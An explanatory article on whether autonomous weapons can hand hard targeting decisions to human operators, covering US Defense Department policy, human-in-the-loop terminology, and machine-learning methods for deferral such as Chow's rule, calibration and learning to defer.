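# Transfer of control to a human as a fallback for autonomous weapons

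## What does it mean for a weapon to hand a decision to a human?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles and shells headed for a ship or base. For more advanced weapons, some designers, officers and lawyers want a safeguard called a handover, in which the weapon passes any decision that exceeds its competence to a human, or to another machine, instead of acting alone. This would let machines handle easy cases quickly while people use their judgement in hard ones. But for a handover to work, the weapon has to detect that a case is hard, a person has to be within reach, and that person has to take over a decision that the machine has already partly made.

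Governments and experts disagree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, which is one reason talks on international rules have fallen short of their goals, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Several influential definitions nevertheless share a core. The US Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses almost the words above. The White House ordered an update to it in June 2026, as the US senator Gallego (2026) noted in a letter to the defence secretary. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains the two verbs: selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes any use of force against it. The weapon need not contain artificial intelligence, and those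 in service when the ICRC wrote generally ran on simple fixed rules.

A United Nations expert group has worked from a similar definition. Its June 2026 draft, discussed in Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The group's chairman told a later United Nations meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

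### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons describe a loop in which a machine senses its surroundings, processes the data and acts. They then describe the human's position relative to this loop.

With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a human approves. According to the ICRC, some countries have sentry guns on their borders that pick out a person without human help but need a human's authorisation to fire.

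With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a human watches and can stop it. For example, an air-defence battery in automatic mode fires at incoming rockets on its own, and a crew member at a console can divert it or switch it off.

A human is out of the loop when the machine acts without anyone approving or supervising it at the time. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, can search for and destroy enemy radars. People who launch such a weapon in autonomous mode do not know beforehand which radar it will hit, or when.

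Sources apply these labels differently. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, equates full autonomy with "out of the loop" and contrasts it with human-supervised weapons. The Department of Defense's glossary classes supervised weapons as autonomous if they can attack without further input. Under the glossary's definition, which fits the one above, a weapon is autonomous if a human is on the loop but not if a human is in the loop.

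A weapon's hardware also doesn't determine the human's role. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security points out that in a 2023 interview, its chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each target. Militaries can also change orders faster than they can change aircraft. An April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

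### Approval, veto and handover

People often use "human in the loop" loosely to describe quite different arrangements. An army can require a person's approval for every attack. It can let the machine attack and give a supervisor a veto. Or it can let the machine decide ordinary cases and refer only the hard ones to a person, which is the arrangement that depends on handover.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the loop metaphor, usefully distinguishes machines that act unless someone halts them from machines that need a positive instruction. If the operator falls asleep, a weapon that needs approval never fires, while a weapon under a veto fires at everything that fits its target profile. Under handover, the result varies by target, because the software first separates ordinary targets from those it refers to the operator. It treats ordinary targets the same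 way whether or not anyone is awake. For a referred target, the result depends on the default action, which is what the weapon does if nobody answers its request, such as breaking off the attack.

The sorting is therefore an important decision in itself, and the weapon's software makes it. If the software classifies a school bus as a troop carrier with high confidence, it treats the bus as an ordinary case and no human hears of it until afterwards. In exchange, the army gains time. If the weapon refers one target in twenty, the same staff can spend twenty times as long on each one as they could if they had to approve every target.

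A takeover happens whenever a human takes back control, whether the machine asked for it or the human acted on their own initiative. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp argue for the unrequested kind. They want states to build command pathways that let people override a weapon when events exceed what its data analysis can handle. In their Cold War example, a computer clearly showed an incoming missile strike and rated its data as highly reliable, but a Soviet officer declined to report the strike, which turned out to be a false alarm.

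That computer gave a wrong result with high confidence. A system in that state sends no request for human control, so a handover scheme would not have helped. The error was stopped only because a person was already watching and had his own doubts. Handover is meant to free people from constant monitoring, but someone who has not been following events must then catch up with them, a difficulty that researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

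### What "too complex" can mean

According to the ICRC, more human control is needed as the environment and the task become more complex. Either can cause problems for a weapon, and the kind of problem determines how a human could help.

Sometimes the identification is uncertain. For example, the camera shows a large vehicle under a tarpaulin, and the software scores it as 60% likely to be a rocket launcher. This is a question of fact, and another pass from a different angle may answer it. A human may help simply because people are good at interpreting odd images, or because they have a second source of information.

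At other times the weapon encounters a situation it was not designed for, such as snow on the ground or refugees on a road that the planners expected to be empty. The score may stay high because the software has no category for what is in front of it. The ICRC notes that engineers can build in a fail-safe that deactivates a system in an unknown environment, but the fail-safe first has to detect that the environment is unknown.

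An order can become outdated in the same way. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Even if every tank is still recognisable, it is unclear whether the original order covers hunting them one by one. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended, the Department of Defense already requires it to end the engagement or get more input from them.

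A legal judgement is different again because it can remain open even when the facts are entirely clear. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A better camera does not help with this judgement, because it depends partly on what the target is worth to the wider operation, and the person who knows that is usually a commander.

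### One munition, one vehicle

In a hypothetical case, an army launches a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. Before launch, a commander sets three limits: a patch of farmland five kilometres across, a window of forty minutes, and a target profile of a tracked vehicle of a certain size with a hot engine. These settings narrow the search, but the munition still selects the target. The UN expert group stated expressly in an earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), that a weapon can fall within the draft's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system even if a human operator set the parameters of the target.

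Eighteen minutes into the flight, the camera picks up a vehicle beside a barn, and the vehicle matches the target profile. If nothing else happened, the munition would attack without handing the decision to a human.

Then eight or nine people come out of the barn and gather round the vehicle. They may be its crew or the family that owns the farm. The profile describes only vehicles, so their presence doesn't affect the match. The munition attacks unless an engineer, perhaps years earlier, wrote a second rule, such as "refer the case if people stand within fifty metres".

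If the rule exists, the munition keeps circling and sends a request by radio, with a few seconds of video. The operator has five other munitions in the air. The battery leaves her about ninety seconds to work out who the people are, what the vehicle is doing there and what destroying it would achieve. She orders the munition to break off, but it may switch to its default action before her order arrives over the same radio link.

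In this scene, the operator has to deal with a question of fact (are these soldiers?), a gap in the design (the profile does not account for people) and a legal judgement (would their deaths be excessive?) at the same time.

Under routine approval, she would have received the picture as soon as the vehicle matched, possibly before anyone left the barn, and her approval could have been out of date within seconds. Under a veto, the munition would have begun its dive unless she happened to be watching the right one of six video feeds.

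### Five conditions and their arithmetic

For the handover to succeed, five things have to go right in order.

1. The weapon recognises its limit. Its software detects the people by the barn and treats them as a reason to refer the case.
2. The request reaches an able receiver. The link works, and the person at the other end has the training, the authority and a free moment.
3. The receiver understands the situation in time, before the vehicle drives off or the battery runs down.
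4. The receiver decides better than the machine would. The comparison is with whatever the munition would have done alone, so a human who merely repeats that choice has added delay and nothing else.
5. The decision takes effect. The order arrives while the munition can still carry it out.

The second condition conflicts with one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. Armies value weapons that keep working through jamming, but jamming also blocks a weapon's requests for human help. Just Security reports that the drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, carried software that could adjust their flight path after they lost the pilot's radio signal.

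This list overlaps with the ICRC's requirements for effective supervision, which are continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a means of intervening. The ICRC's requirements omit the first condition, recognition by the weapon, because a supervisor does the noticing. As a safeguard, the ICRC also suggests always alerting the operator before the system begins an attack, with enough time to respond. That would make the first condition unnecessary, but it would also send every case to a human and so lose the saving in attention that makes handover attractive.

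The conditions multiply. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the weapon recognises its limit, *p*₂ the probability that the request then reaches an able receiver, and so on, each probability taking success at the earlier steps as given. The probability that the whole handover succeeds is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

If each of the five probabilities is 0.9, then *P* = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. These figures are illustrative and were not measured on any weapon. The formula does not assume that the steps are independent, because each probability is conditional on the steps before it.

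Five steps that each look reliable can thus make a process that fails two times in five. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 77% of the time. To raise that to 90%, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. One weak step can also make the process unreliable even when the other four are strong. With four steps at 99% and one at 50%, the process succeeds 48% of the time.

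A failed handover does not always lead to a wrongful attack. If each step works 90% of the time, the weapon fails to recognise its limit in 100 of 1,000 hard cases and treats the target as ordinary. In another 90, nobody is able to answer the request, so the weapon takes its default action. If that action is to break off, the munition spares the people by the barn but leaves the vehicle free to fight. In 81 cases the receiver does not understand the scene in time, in about 73 the receiver's decision is no better than the machine's would have been, and in about 66 a good decision comes too late to matter. A cautious default action can limit the damage from a dead link or a slow reply, but it does not help in the first 100 cases because the munition never sends a request.

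## Who has proposed handover as a fallback, and what did they assume?

Handover appeals to designers because machines and people fail at different things. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, Mica Endsley, issued as advice rather than policy, describes automation as fast and consistent in situations its programmers foresaw, but often prone to breaking down in others. It describes people as slower with large volumes of data and unable to concentrate for long periods, but able to keep a mission's purpose in mind and to reason about unfamiliar situations by analogy with familiar ones. Endsley's office expected the need for human intervention to decline but not disappear, partly because military systems face enemies and so will meet situations that no designer considered.

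A weapon that refers only hard cases to its operators would also take up less of their attention. For example, a group of weapons might encounter 1,000 possible targets, 50 of them hard to judge, with software that gets 1% of the ordinary cases and 40% of the hard ones wrong. On its own, the software would make about 30 errors. An operator who had to approve all 1,000 in a hurry might get 5% wrong, or 50. If the software referred only the 50 hard cases, and the operator had time to think and got 10% of them wrong, the total would be about 15.

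The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning behind them is general. Compared with a weapon acting alone, the number of errors that handover avoids is

*S* = *H* × *r* × (*m* − *h*)

where *H* is the number of hard cases, *r* is the share of them that the weapon refers, and *m* and *h* are the error rates of the machine and the operator on those cases. In the example, *S* = 50 × 1 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 15. If the weapon recognises only half of the hard cases, the benefit halves. If a distracted operator does no better than the software, there is no benefit. The formula leaves out ordinary cases that the weapon refers by mistake, which take up the operator's time and so tend to raise *h*.

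### Control that passes back and forth

The Air Force scientists proposed flexible autonomy, their term for adjustable autonomy, in which control passes between human and machine during operation. It can apply to a single function, a subsystem or an entire vehicle, and can range from manual control to a system that no human can interrupt. They wrote that control has to move as circumstances change, because no system will work perfectly in every situation, and that the transition has to be "smooth, simple and seamless".

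They could point to one transfer of control that F-16 fighters already performed. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continuously checks whether the plane is about to hit the ground. It takes control at the last possible instant, flies the recovery and returns the plane to the pilot with its wings level. But the task is narrow, its trigger is unambiguous, and the pilot gets back a stable aircraft. The operator of the munition circling the barn would have to take over while the problem was still unsolved and the battery was running down.

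Under flexible autonomy, the airman usually decides when to use automation and when to take a task back. The decision depends on how much the airman trusts the system in that situation, whether anyone can check its work as it happens, and how much harm a mistake could do. The scientists wanted the airman to make this choice because making it keeps people engaged and makes them less likely to lose track of events.

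The U.S. Air Force document allows exceptions when the airman has lost consciousness or communications, when an incoming missile or cyberattack leaves no time, and when a collision is imminent. In all of these, control moves from a person to a machine, the reverse of a handover. The airman is still largely responsible for noticing when the software can't handle a situation. The scientists said an airman must be able to tell, among other things, whether the system is still operating within the range of situations its programmers covered.

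The same document draws on some four decades of research and experience to list reasons to doubt that transitions will be smooth. People who oversee automation are slow to notice a fault and then slow to diagnose it, and their vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes. Automation often removes work when a pilot already has little to do and adds it during take-off and landing. A faulty recommendation makes people more likely to err. Operators of remote aircraft also face delays of two seconds or more and video that degrades or cuts out. The radio links that let people intervene give an enemy another way to attack the system.

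The scientists also warned that brittle automation leaves the airman to troubleshoot difficult cases, often with little idea of what the machine has been doing. This closely resembles handover, and they presented it as a defect of past systems. They wanted machines that needed human intervention less often, and they wanted human and machine to constantly exchange data, interpretations and predictions. The document includes design guidelines for both. "Smooth, simple and seamless" was therefore a goal for engineers, and the evidence in the document mostly concerns the obstacles to it.

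The scientists set a stricter limit for weapons. They called human decision-making over the use of force a fundamental requirement and described this as consistent with Pentagon directives, although the main directive requires less.

### The Pentagon's rule: break off or ask

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has governed American autonomous weapons since November 2012. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. Paul Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) describes the reissue as the first major update. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive.

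Both versions of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons include a form of handover. The 2012 version required weapons to complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. Weapons that could not do so had to "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input before continuing the engagement". The 2023 version requires such a weapon to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

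The 2012 rule mentioned only time, whereas the 2023 rule adds geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints. A munition that left its permitted area before its time ran out would not have triggered the 2012 rule, but it would trigger the 2023 one. The 2023 rule also replaces "seek" with "obtain", which is stricter because a weapon that requests input and gets no reply has sought input but not obtained it. However, the 2012 text said that testing and training would "ensure" this behaviour, while the 2023 text asks only for "sufficient confidence" in it.

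The drafters also deleted "human" before "operator", but the new text defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out after comparing the two versions. The deletion therefore doesn't seem to allow another machine to answer.

The weapon starts this transfer when it cannot finish an engagement as its commander and operator intended. At the barn, the munition is on time and inside its area, so the people around the vehicle trigger the rule only if the commander's intentions about bystanders count as an operational constraint and the software can detect a breach of it. The directive requires realistic testing of the weapon's behaviour but prescribes no method for recognising such a breach.

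The directive permits handover but doesn't require it, since a weapon that always breaks off and never contacts anyone also complies. It also doesn't treat breaking off as the right response to every doubt. Its definition of failure covers jamming, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The drafters added that minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging targets, but reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives.

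The directive is stricter about operators. The armed services must certify that operators are trained in a weapon's capabilities, and must give them displays they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon assumes that the operator can act fast enough to stop an engagement, including after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Whether a person can do that depends on how fast the weapon fires and how closely the person has been watching.

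### The missing clause on lost communications

The 2012 directive had a separate provision for a broken communications link. It applied to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, when they were aboard or integrated with unmanned platforms. Designers had to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" such a weapon did not select and engage targets that an authorised human had not already selected. The provision did not cover autonomous weapons, which do not need a link to select targets.

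The 2023 directive omits this provision and mentions degraded communications only as a possible cause of failure. The practical difference may be small. In 2012, a semi-autonomous weapon had to meet the provision, among other conditions, to skip a special review by senior officials. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon still cannot skip that review if it has a mode in which its makers intend it to act autonomously. A drone designed to choose its own targets when its link fails would therefore need senior approval under either version. But designers no longer have an explicit instruction about what a semi-autonomous weapon must not do when it loses contact.

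Whether a weapon is classified as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on its intended use as well as its hardware and software. According to Just Security, some weapons that can act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how troops use them. Changing that restriction could therefore change a weapon's classification without any change to its software.

### Judgement without a human in the loop

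Both versions of the directive require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither requires a human in the loop. In an August 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander who chooses the area, the time window and the target profile may have exercised appropriate judgement before launch, even if nobody is available to take control afterwards.

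Many Pentagon representatives have reassured audiences that policy guarantees a human in the loop, according to an essay in Providence, a US magazine. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg the same in June 2026. According to the essay, the only such commitment in American defence policy is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and that commitment covers actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

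The essay also shows that the phrase "in the loop" is ambiguous. A fighter pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and releases an AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates an intercept. Whether the pilot is in the loop depends on whether the loop includes the decision to release the missile or only the missile's final search. Only the second description raises the question of handover, because by the time of the final search the pilot's decision may rest on old information.

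These provisions may soon change. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the task as a rewrite. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version as of early October.

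### Re-entry into weapons that act alone

Jensen and Sharp, of Brigham Young University, assume a future in which armies have already taken people out of the loop. In their Lieber Institute article, they predict that states will field fully autonomous weapons if their survival depends on it. The Pentagon similarly warns in its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that the speed of future warfare and rivals' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV.

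Jensen and Sharp assume that states will have checked beforehand that the weapons can comply with the law of armed conflict, and will have built in the command pathways a human needs to retake control. The human starts the transfer in a rare situation that the weapon's data analysis does not account for. That person therefore has to be following events closely enough to notice the problem, and has to know or suspect something that the analysis leaves out.

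Jensen and Sharp do not assume that people will be willing to intervene. Armies adopt autonomous weapons because they process more information faster and more accurately, and this same advantage makes people doubt their own judgement when they disagree with the machine. Jensen and Sharp expect this hesitation to grow as the weapons prove more accurate. They want states to keep telling people that intervention is sometimes right, but they also want to hold individuals responsible for unjustified interventions.

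They expect people to defer to these weapons partly because the weapons will perform cost-benefit analyses that humans cannot do as quickly, if at all. This creates a harder problem for their account, because a commander who cannot repeat the analysis cannot check it before the weapon fires. The pathway would then help mainly when the commander has independent information, or when calling off the attack is clearly safer.

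Jensen and Sharp also argue that no responsible commander wants a weapon they cannot control, or at least turn off. A commander who has doubts about the munition above the barn needs only a working link to turn it off, but taking over its decision requires finding out who the people are and judging whether an attack would be lawful.

### Arkin's governor and its override

Before the Pentagon issued its directive, Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology described a related design, the "ethical governor", in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). This software component checks each attack a robot proposes against constraints that encode the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The robot holds fire unless at least one constraint requires it to use force and none forbids it.

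An operator can override the governor by stopping an attack it permits or ordering one it blocks. If the operator orders a blocked attack, the software first reports why it withheld fire, and the operator takes responsibility for the result.

The human starts this transfer too, when they disagree with the governor. The default action is to hold fire, so a blocked attack can wait for a person without endangering bystanders. A permitted attack goes ahead without that wait. If the sensors mistake a tractor for a missile launcher, the governor applies correct rules to a false description and lets the robot fire, unless an operator happens to be watching and stops it. Letting the operator order a blocked attack helps if the operator has a more accurate picture of the scene than the software has, but it removes a safeguard if the operator is merely in a hurry.

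### Which conditions the proposals cover

Of the five conditions for a successful handover, each proposal provides for some and assumes the rest.

| Proposal | Argues or provides for | Takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense) | An able receiver, through training; understanding, through clear displays; a decision that takes effect, through procedures for switching functions off | That the weapon recognises its limit; that the operator decides better than the machine |
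| Flexible autonomy (U.S. Air Force) | Understanding in time, through shared situation awareness; better human decisions in novel situations | Recognition, which falls largely to the airman; working links, a subject the scientists left to a later volume |
| Re-entry (Jensen and Sharp, Lieber Institute) | Better human decisions in rare cases; a decision that takes effect, through command pathways | That a person notices the problem, is available and understands it in time |
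| Ethical governor (Arkin) | Recognition of limits that programmers can write as rules; understanding, through explanations of blocked attacks | An available operator, a better decision and a working link |

The proposals are most specific about things an army can buy or order, such as a display, a training course or a command channel. They are much less specific about how to recognize when a handover is needed. Arkin's governor addresses this directly, but only for limits that someone has written down in advance and that the sensors can detect. The Air Force scientists, like Jensen and Sharp, rely mainly on a person to notice the need.

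## How could a weapon know that a decision is beyond it?

A weapon cannot assess its own competence in general, but its software can calculate several warning signs. An image classifier labels the objects in the camera picture and gives each label a confidence score, and the weapon can transfer the decision to a human when the score is low. A second program can measure how far a scene differs from the classifier's training images. Engineers can also install several models and have the weapon refer a target to a human when the models disagree, or write fixed limits on place, time and target into the code. They can also train a model to predict whether a human would judge a case better than the machine, a method called learning to defer.

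### When asking is worth the cost

The confidence threshold goes back to early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a problem of statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. A rejection meant that the machine declined to read a character, which corresponds to a weapon handing a decision over to a human. Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and engineers now call the resulting threshold Chow's rule.

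The rule follows from comparing two costs. Suppose the software has settled on its best answer in a particular case, and let *m* be the chance that this answer is wrong. Let *W* be the cost of a wrong decision, *C* the cost of a correct one and *R* the cost of a handover. If the weapon decides alone, the expected cost is

*m* × *W* + (1 − *m*) × *C*

A handover costs *R*. The weapon should therefore hand over when the first amount is larger than *R*, and solving for *m* gives

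*m* > (*R* − *C*) / (*W* − *C*)

If a wrong engagement has a loss of 100, a handover 5 and a correct decision 0, the weapon should hand over when the chance of error is above 5/100, or 5%. At a 2% chance of error, the expected loss from deciding is 2, so the weapon keeps the decision. At a 20% chance, the expected loss is 20, so it hands over. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) proves the rule by minimising the loss in each case separately. This works as long as a handover in one case doesn't change the losses in the next, which is no longer true when requests tire the operator.

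Someone has to choose these penalties. If a commander sets the penalty for a wrong engagement at 1,000, the threshold drops to 0.5% and the operators get many more requests. If the penalty for a handover is 20 because the operators are swamped, the threshold rises to 20%. Different mistakes can also have different penalties. An army might set the penalty at 100 for attacking a farmer's tractor and at 10 for flying past a rocket launcher. With a handover penalty of 5, the weapon would then have to hand over the decision before any attack with more than a 5% chance of error, but it could fly past a doubtful object unless the chance of missing a launcher exceeded 50%.

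### When the confidence score is wrong

Chow's rule requires the true chance of error, but the software has only an estimate. Suppose a model reports 98% confidence in a set of targets but is correct for 70% of them. Its estimated chance of error is 2%, well under the threshold, so the weapon does not hand over the decision. The true expected loss from attacking is 0.3 × 100 = 30, compared with 5 for a handover. If the weapon attacked 1,000 such targets, it would attack about 300 of them wrongly without requesting a handover for any.

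Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2000, when *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class of object. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

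A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in about 98% of the cases where its confidence is 98%. Engineers can adjust a badly calibrated model after training. In a common method called temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen by testing the model on images with known labels. In the example above, this could lower the 98% to something like 70%, and the weapon would ask for help. But the adjustment works only if the labeled images resemble the images the weapon captures in combat.

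Temperature scaling also does little to sort hard cases from easy ones, which matters when an operator has time for only a fixed number of requests. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested several methods on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling significantly improved calibration but didn't improve the selection of cases to pass on. Combining several separately trained networks did improve it, because this changed the ranking of the cases.

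Calibration gets worse under distribution shift, when the images in use differ from the training images. A new season, camera or country can cause such a shift. The same work tested this with cancer detection images from a different hospital system than the training images, and with artificial data that the researchers sheared, rotated and moved. As the shift grew, the models' choices of which cases to pass on fell further short of the ideal, and the models became "over-confidently wrong".

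The test closest to a drone's view of the ground is in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examined models for geospatial images. Each model could abstain on the 10% of images it was least confident about. On clean images, the models tended to be more confident when they were right. As the shift became more severe, the accuracy gained by abstaining fell to zero, which is no better than choosing the 10% at random. For the most overconfident models the gain turned negative, meaning that they abstained on images they were more likely than average to get right.

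This would remove most of the benefit of handover. In the example of 1,000 targets, 50 of them hard, referring the hard ones to the operator avoided 15 errors. If the weapon instead referred 50 targets at random, two or three of them would be hard, and the operator's help with those would avoid less than one error.

### Unfamiliar scenes and split votes

One reason for false confidence is that many classifiers have to divide 100% probability among the labels they know. If the only labels are tank, truck and car, the classifier has to label a combine harvester as one of them, and it may label it a tank with 97% confidence.

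A detector for unfamiliar inputs can work without the labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers describing its features, and the detector compares this list with those for the training images. If even the nearest training image is too far away, the weapon refers the case to a human. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the models' confidence couldn't reveal the shift, so a separate check like this seems necessary. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* likewise recommends supplementing a confidence threshold with shift detection or a more robust ranking of cases.

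Such a detector measures how unusual an image is, not how hard the decision is. Fresh snow may make an image look very unusual without making any difference to the attack. The people beside the vehicle at the barn may look ordinary, especially if the training images often showed crews standing next to their vehicles.

False alarms are the other difficulty, because unfamiliar cases are usually rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets are unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. It sends the operator 18 justified requests and 49 false ones, so nearly three in four requests waste her time. A stricter setting would cut the false alarms but miss more of the unfamiliar targets. (These figures are illustrative.)

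Disagreement between models is another kind of warning. If three networks classify an object as a truck and two as a rocket launcher, the split is a good reason to hand the decision to a human. But the networks usually learn from the same images and so have the same gaps. If none of those images showed a green school bus, the five networks may all classify one as a troop carrier. Running five networks also takes computing power, which is scarce on a small munition.

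### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every handover, as if the human were equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) argued that a model should also consider the human's weaknesses. In its medical example, a model is bad at detecting a type of melanoma that lacks pigment. Chow's rule would send these cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The paper proved that the older approach is a special case of its own, in which the human's expected loss is the same on every case.

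The change is easy to see in the cost comparison. Let *h* be the chance that the operator gets this case wrong. With the costs used above, a handover now costs 5 + 100*h* instead of 5, so the weapon should hand over when

*m* > *h* + 0.05

The threshold is 15% for an operator who gets 10% of such cases wrong and 35% for one who gets 30% wrong. The overconfident model with a true error rate of 30% should hand over to the first operator but not the second.

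To learn this policy, the software needs a record of the human's past answers. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed how to train a single network both to classify cases and to decide when to defer. They added "defer" to the list of labels and rewarded the network for choosing it on cases that the expert had got right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the network learns the best possible policy, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Training for both tasks together also lets the classifier concentrate on cases where the expert is weak.

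An army would find this record hard to assemble. The record must include operators' decisions on realistic targets and the truth about each target, and after a strike the army may learn that truth late or never.

The policy also chooses only between the software and the operator. Suppose the software has a 40% chance of misjudging the vehicle under the tarpaulin, and the operator, who has the same grainy video, has a 45% chance. Learning to defer leaves the decision with the software, which may then attack. If letting the vehicle go is a tenth as bad as misjudging it, breaking off is much better than relying on either judgement. Weapon designers would have to add breaking off as a third option, and how bad it is to wait or break off depends on the mission.

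### Experts who get tired

If the software is trained on decisions by rested experts, it will overestimate the accuracy of tired ones. Suppose the operator's error rate is 10% in the training record but 30% after a long shift. If the machine has a 20% chance of misjudging a target, the software will hand over the decision because the operator's recorded error rate is lower. With a tired operator, the handover raises the chance of error from 20% to 30%, which makes a wrongful attack more likely.

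Human accuracy can shift within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues then measured how much accuracy a system loses by ignoring changes in a person's performance over time. They gave a system sequences of 50 photographs and let it defer to a simulated expert, modelled on a real person whose accuracy at labelling images fell sharply after about the thirtieth image. A standard deferral system got 90.4% of the photographs right, while a version with a separate deferral setting for each position in the sequence got 93.8%. With simulated experts modelled on two other people, the gains were about 2 points and 1 point. The gains were similar when the researchers used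 the three people's real answers, though the smallest could have been chance. The researchers also tested chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over a working week, exaggerating the fatigue to make differences between the methods easier to see. Adapting to the fatigue raised the system's score from 0.792 to 0.837, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Most of the improvement came from knowing the pattern of fatigue in advance. Another version of the system also received feedback on whether the expert's recent answers had been correct. Withholding this feedback lowered performance by at most 0.36 points when the expert tired as expected, but feedback mattered more after an unexpected drop in accuracy. In combat, an operator's fatigue is unlikely to follow a pattern from training, and feedback on her last decision may take days. Mou and colleagues add that a system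 that rarely defers cannot detect when the expert has recovered.

Handovers themselves add to the fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accounts for this by counting how many cases the human has already taken and weighing each new request against later ones. The simulated humans improved briefly and then declined. On CIFAR-100, their accuracy peaked at 80% to 100% and fell towards 40% to 50%. The classifier alone got 65% right, so late in a session it was often more accurate than the human. Across four image collections, the system generally beat four earlier deferral methods at every level of human involvement.

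Zhang and colleagues assumed that cases handled by the machine require no effort from the human. That suits someone who rests between requests, but an operator watching six video feeds can tire without receiving any requests. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers a harder situation, in which experts drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing and are not always available. But in all these experiments the expert receives a complete case, such as a photograph or a text. None tests a person who is rested but unprepared and has to work out what happened before a video clip began.

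Applying this research to weapons is also uncomfortable, because a fatigue-aware system responds to an exhausted operator by making more decisions itself. This raises accuracy when the task is sorting photographs, but on a munition it means more attacks that no human has considered, at a time when the human is least able to notice a mistake. Mou and colleagues warn that their method can reduce human oversight if the model errs, and they want experts to remain able to override it.

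### Sure of the object, ignorant of the law

Confidence scores, novelty detectors and ensembles all concern uncertainty about what an object is. Something else in the scene, such as the people around the vehicle at the barn, can make a decision too complex for the software even when the object's identity is certain.

Let *u* be the chance that attacking a correctly identified target would be wrong for a reason of this kind. The chance that the whole engagement is wrong is then

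1 − (1 − *m*) × (1 − *u*)

If *m* is 1% and *u* is 20%, the result is 20.8%, about four times the threshold for a handover. But the software calculates only *m*, so it gets 1% and doesn't hand over the decision. Calibrating *m* better wouldn't help, because the 1% is already accurate.

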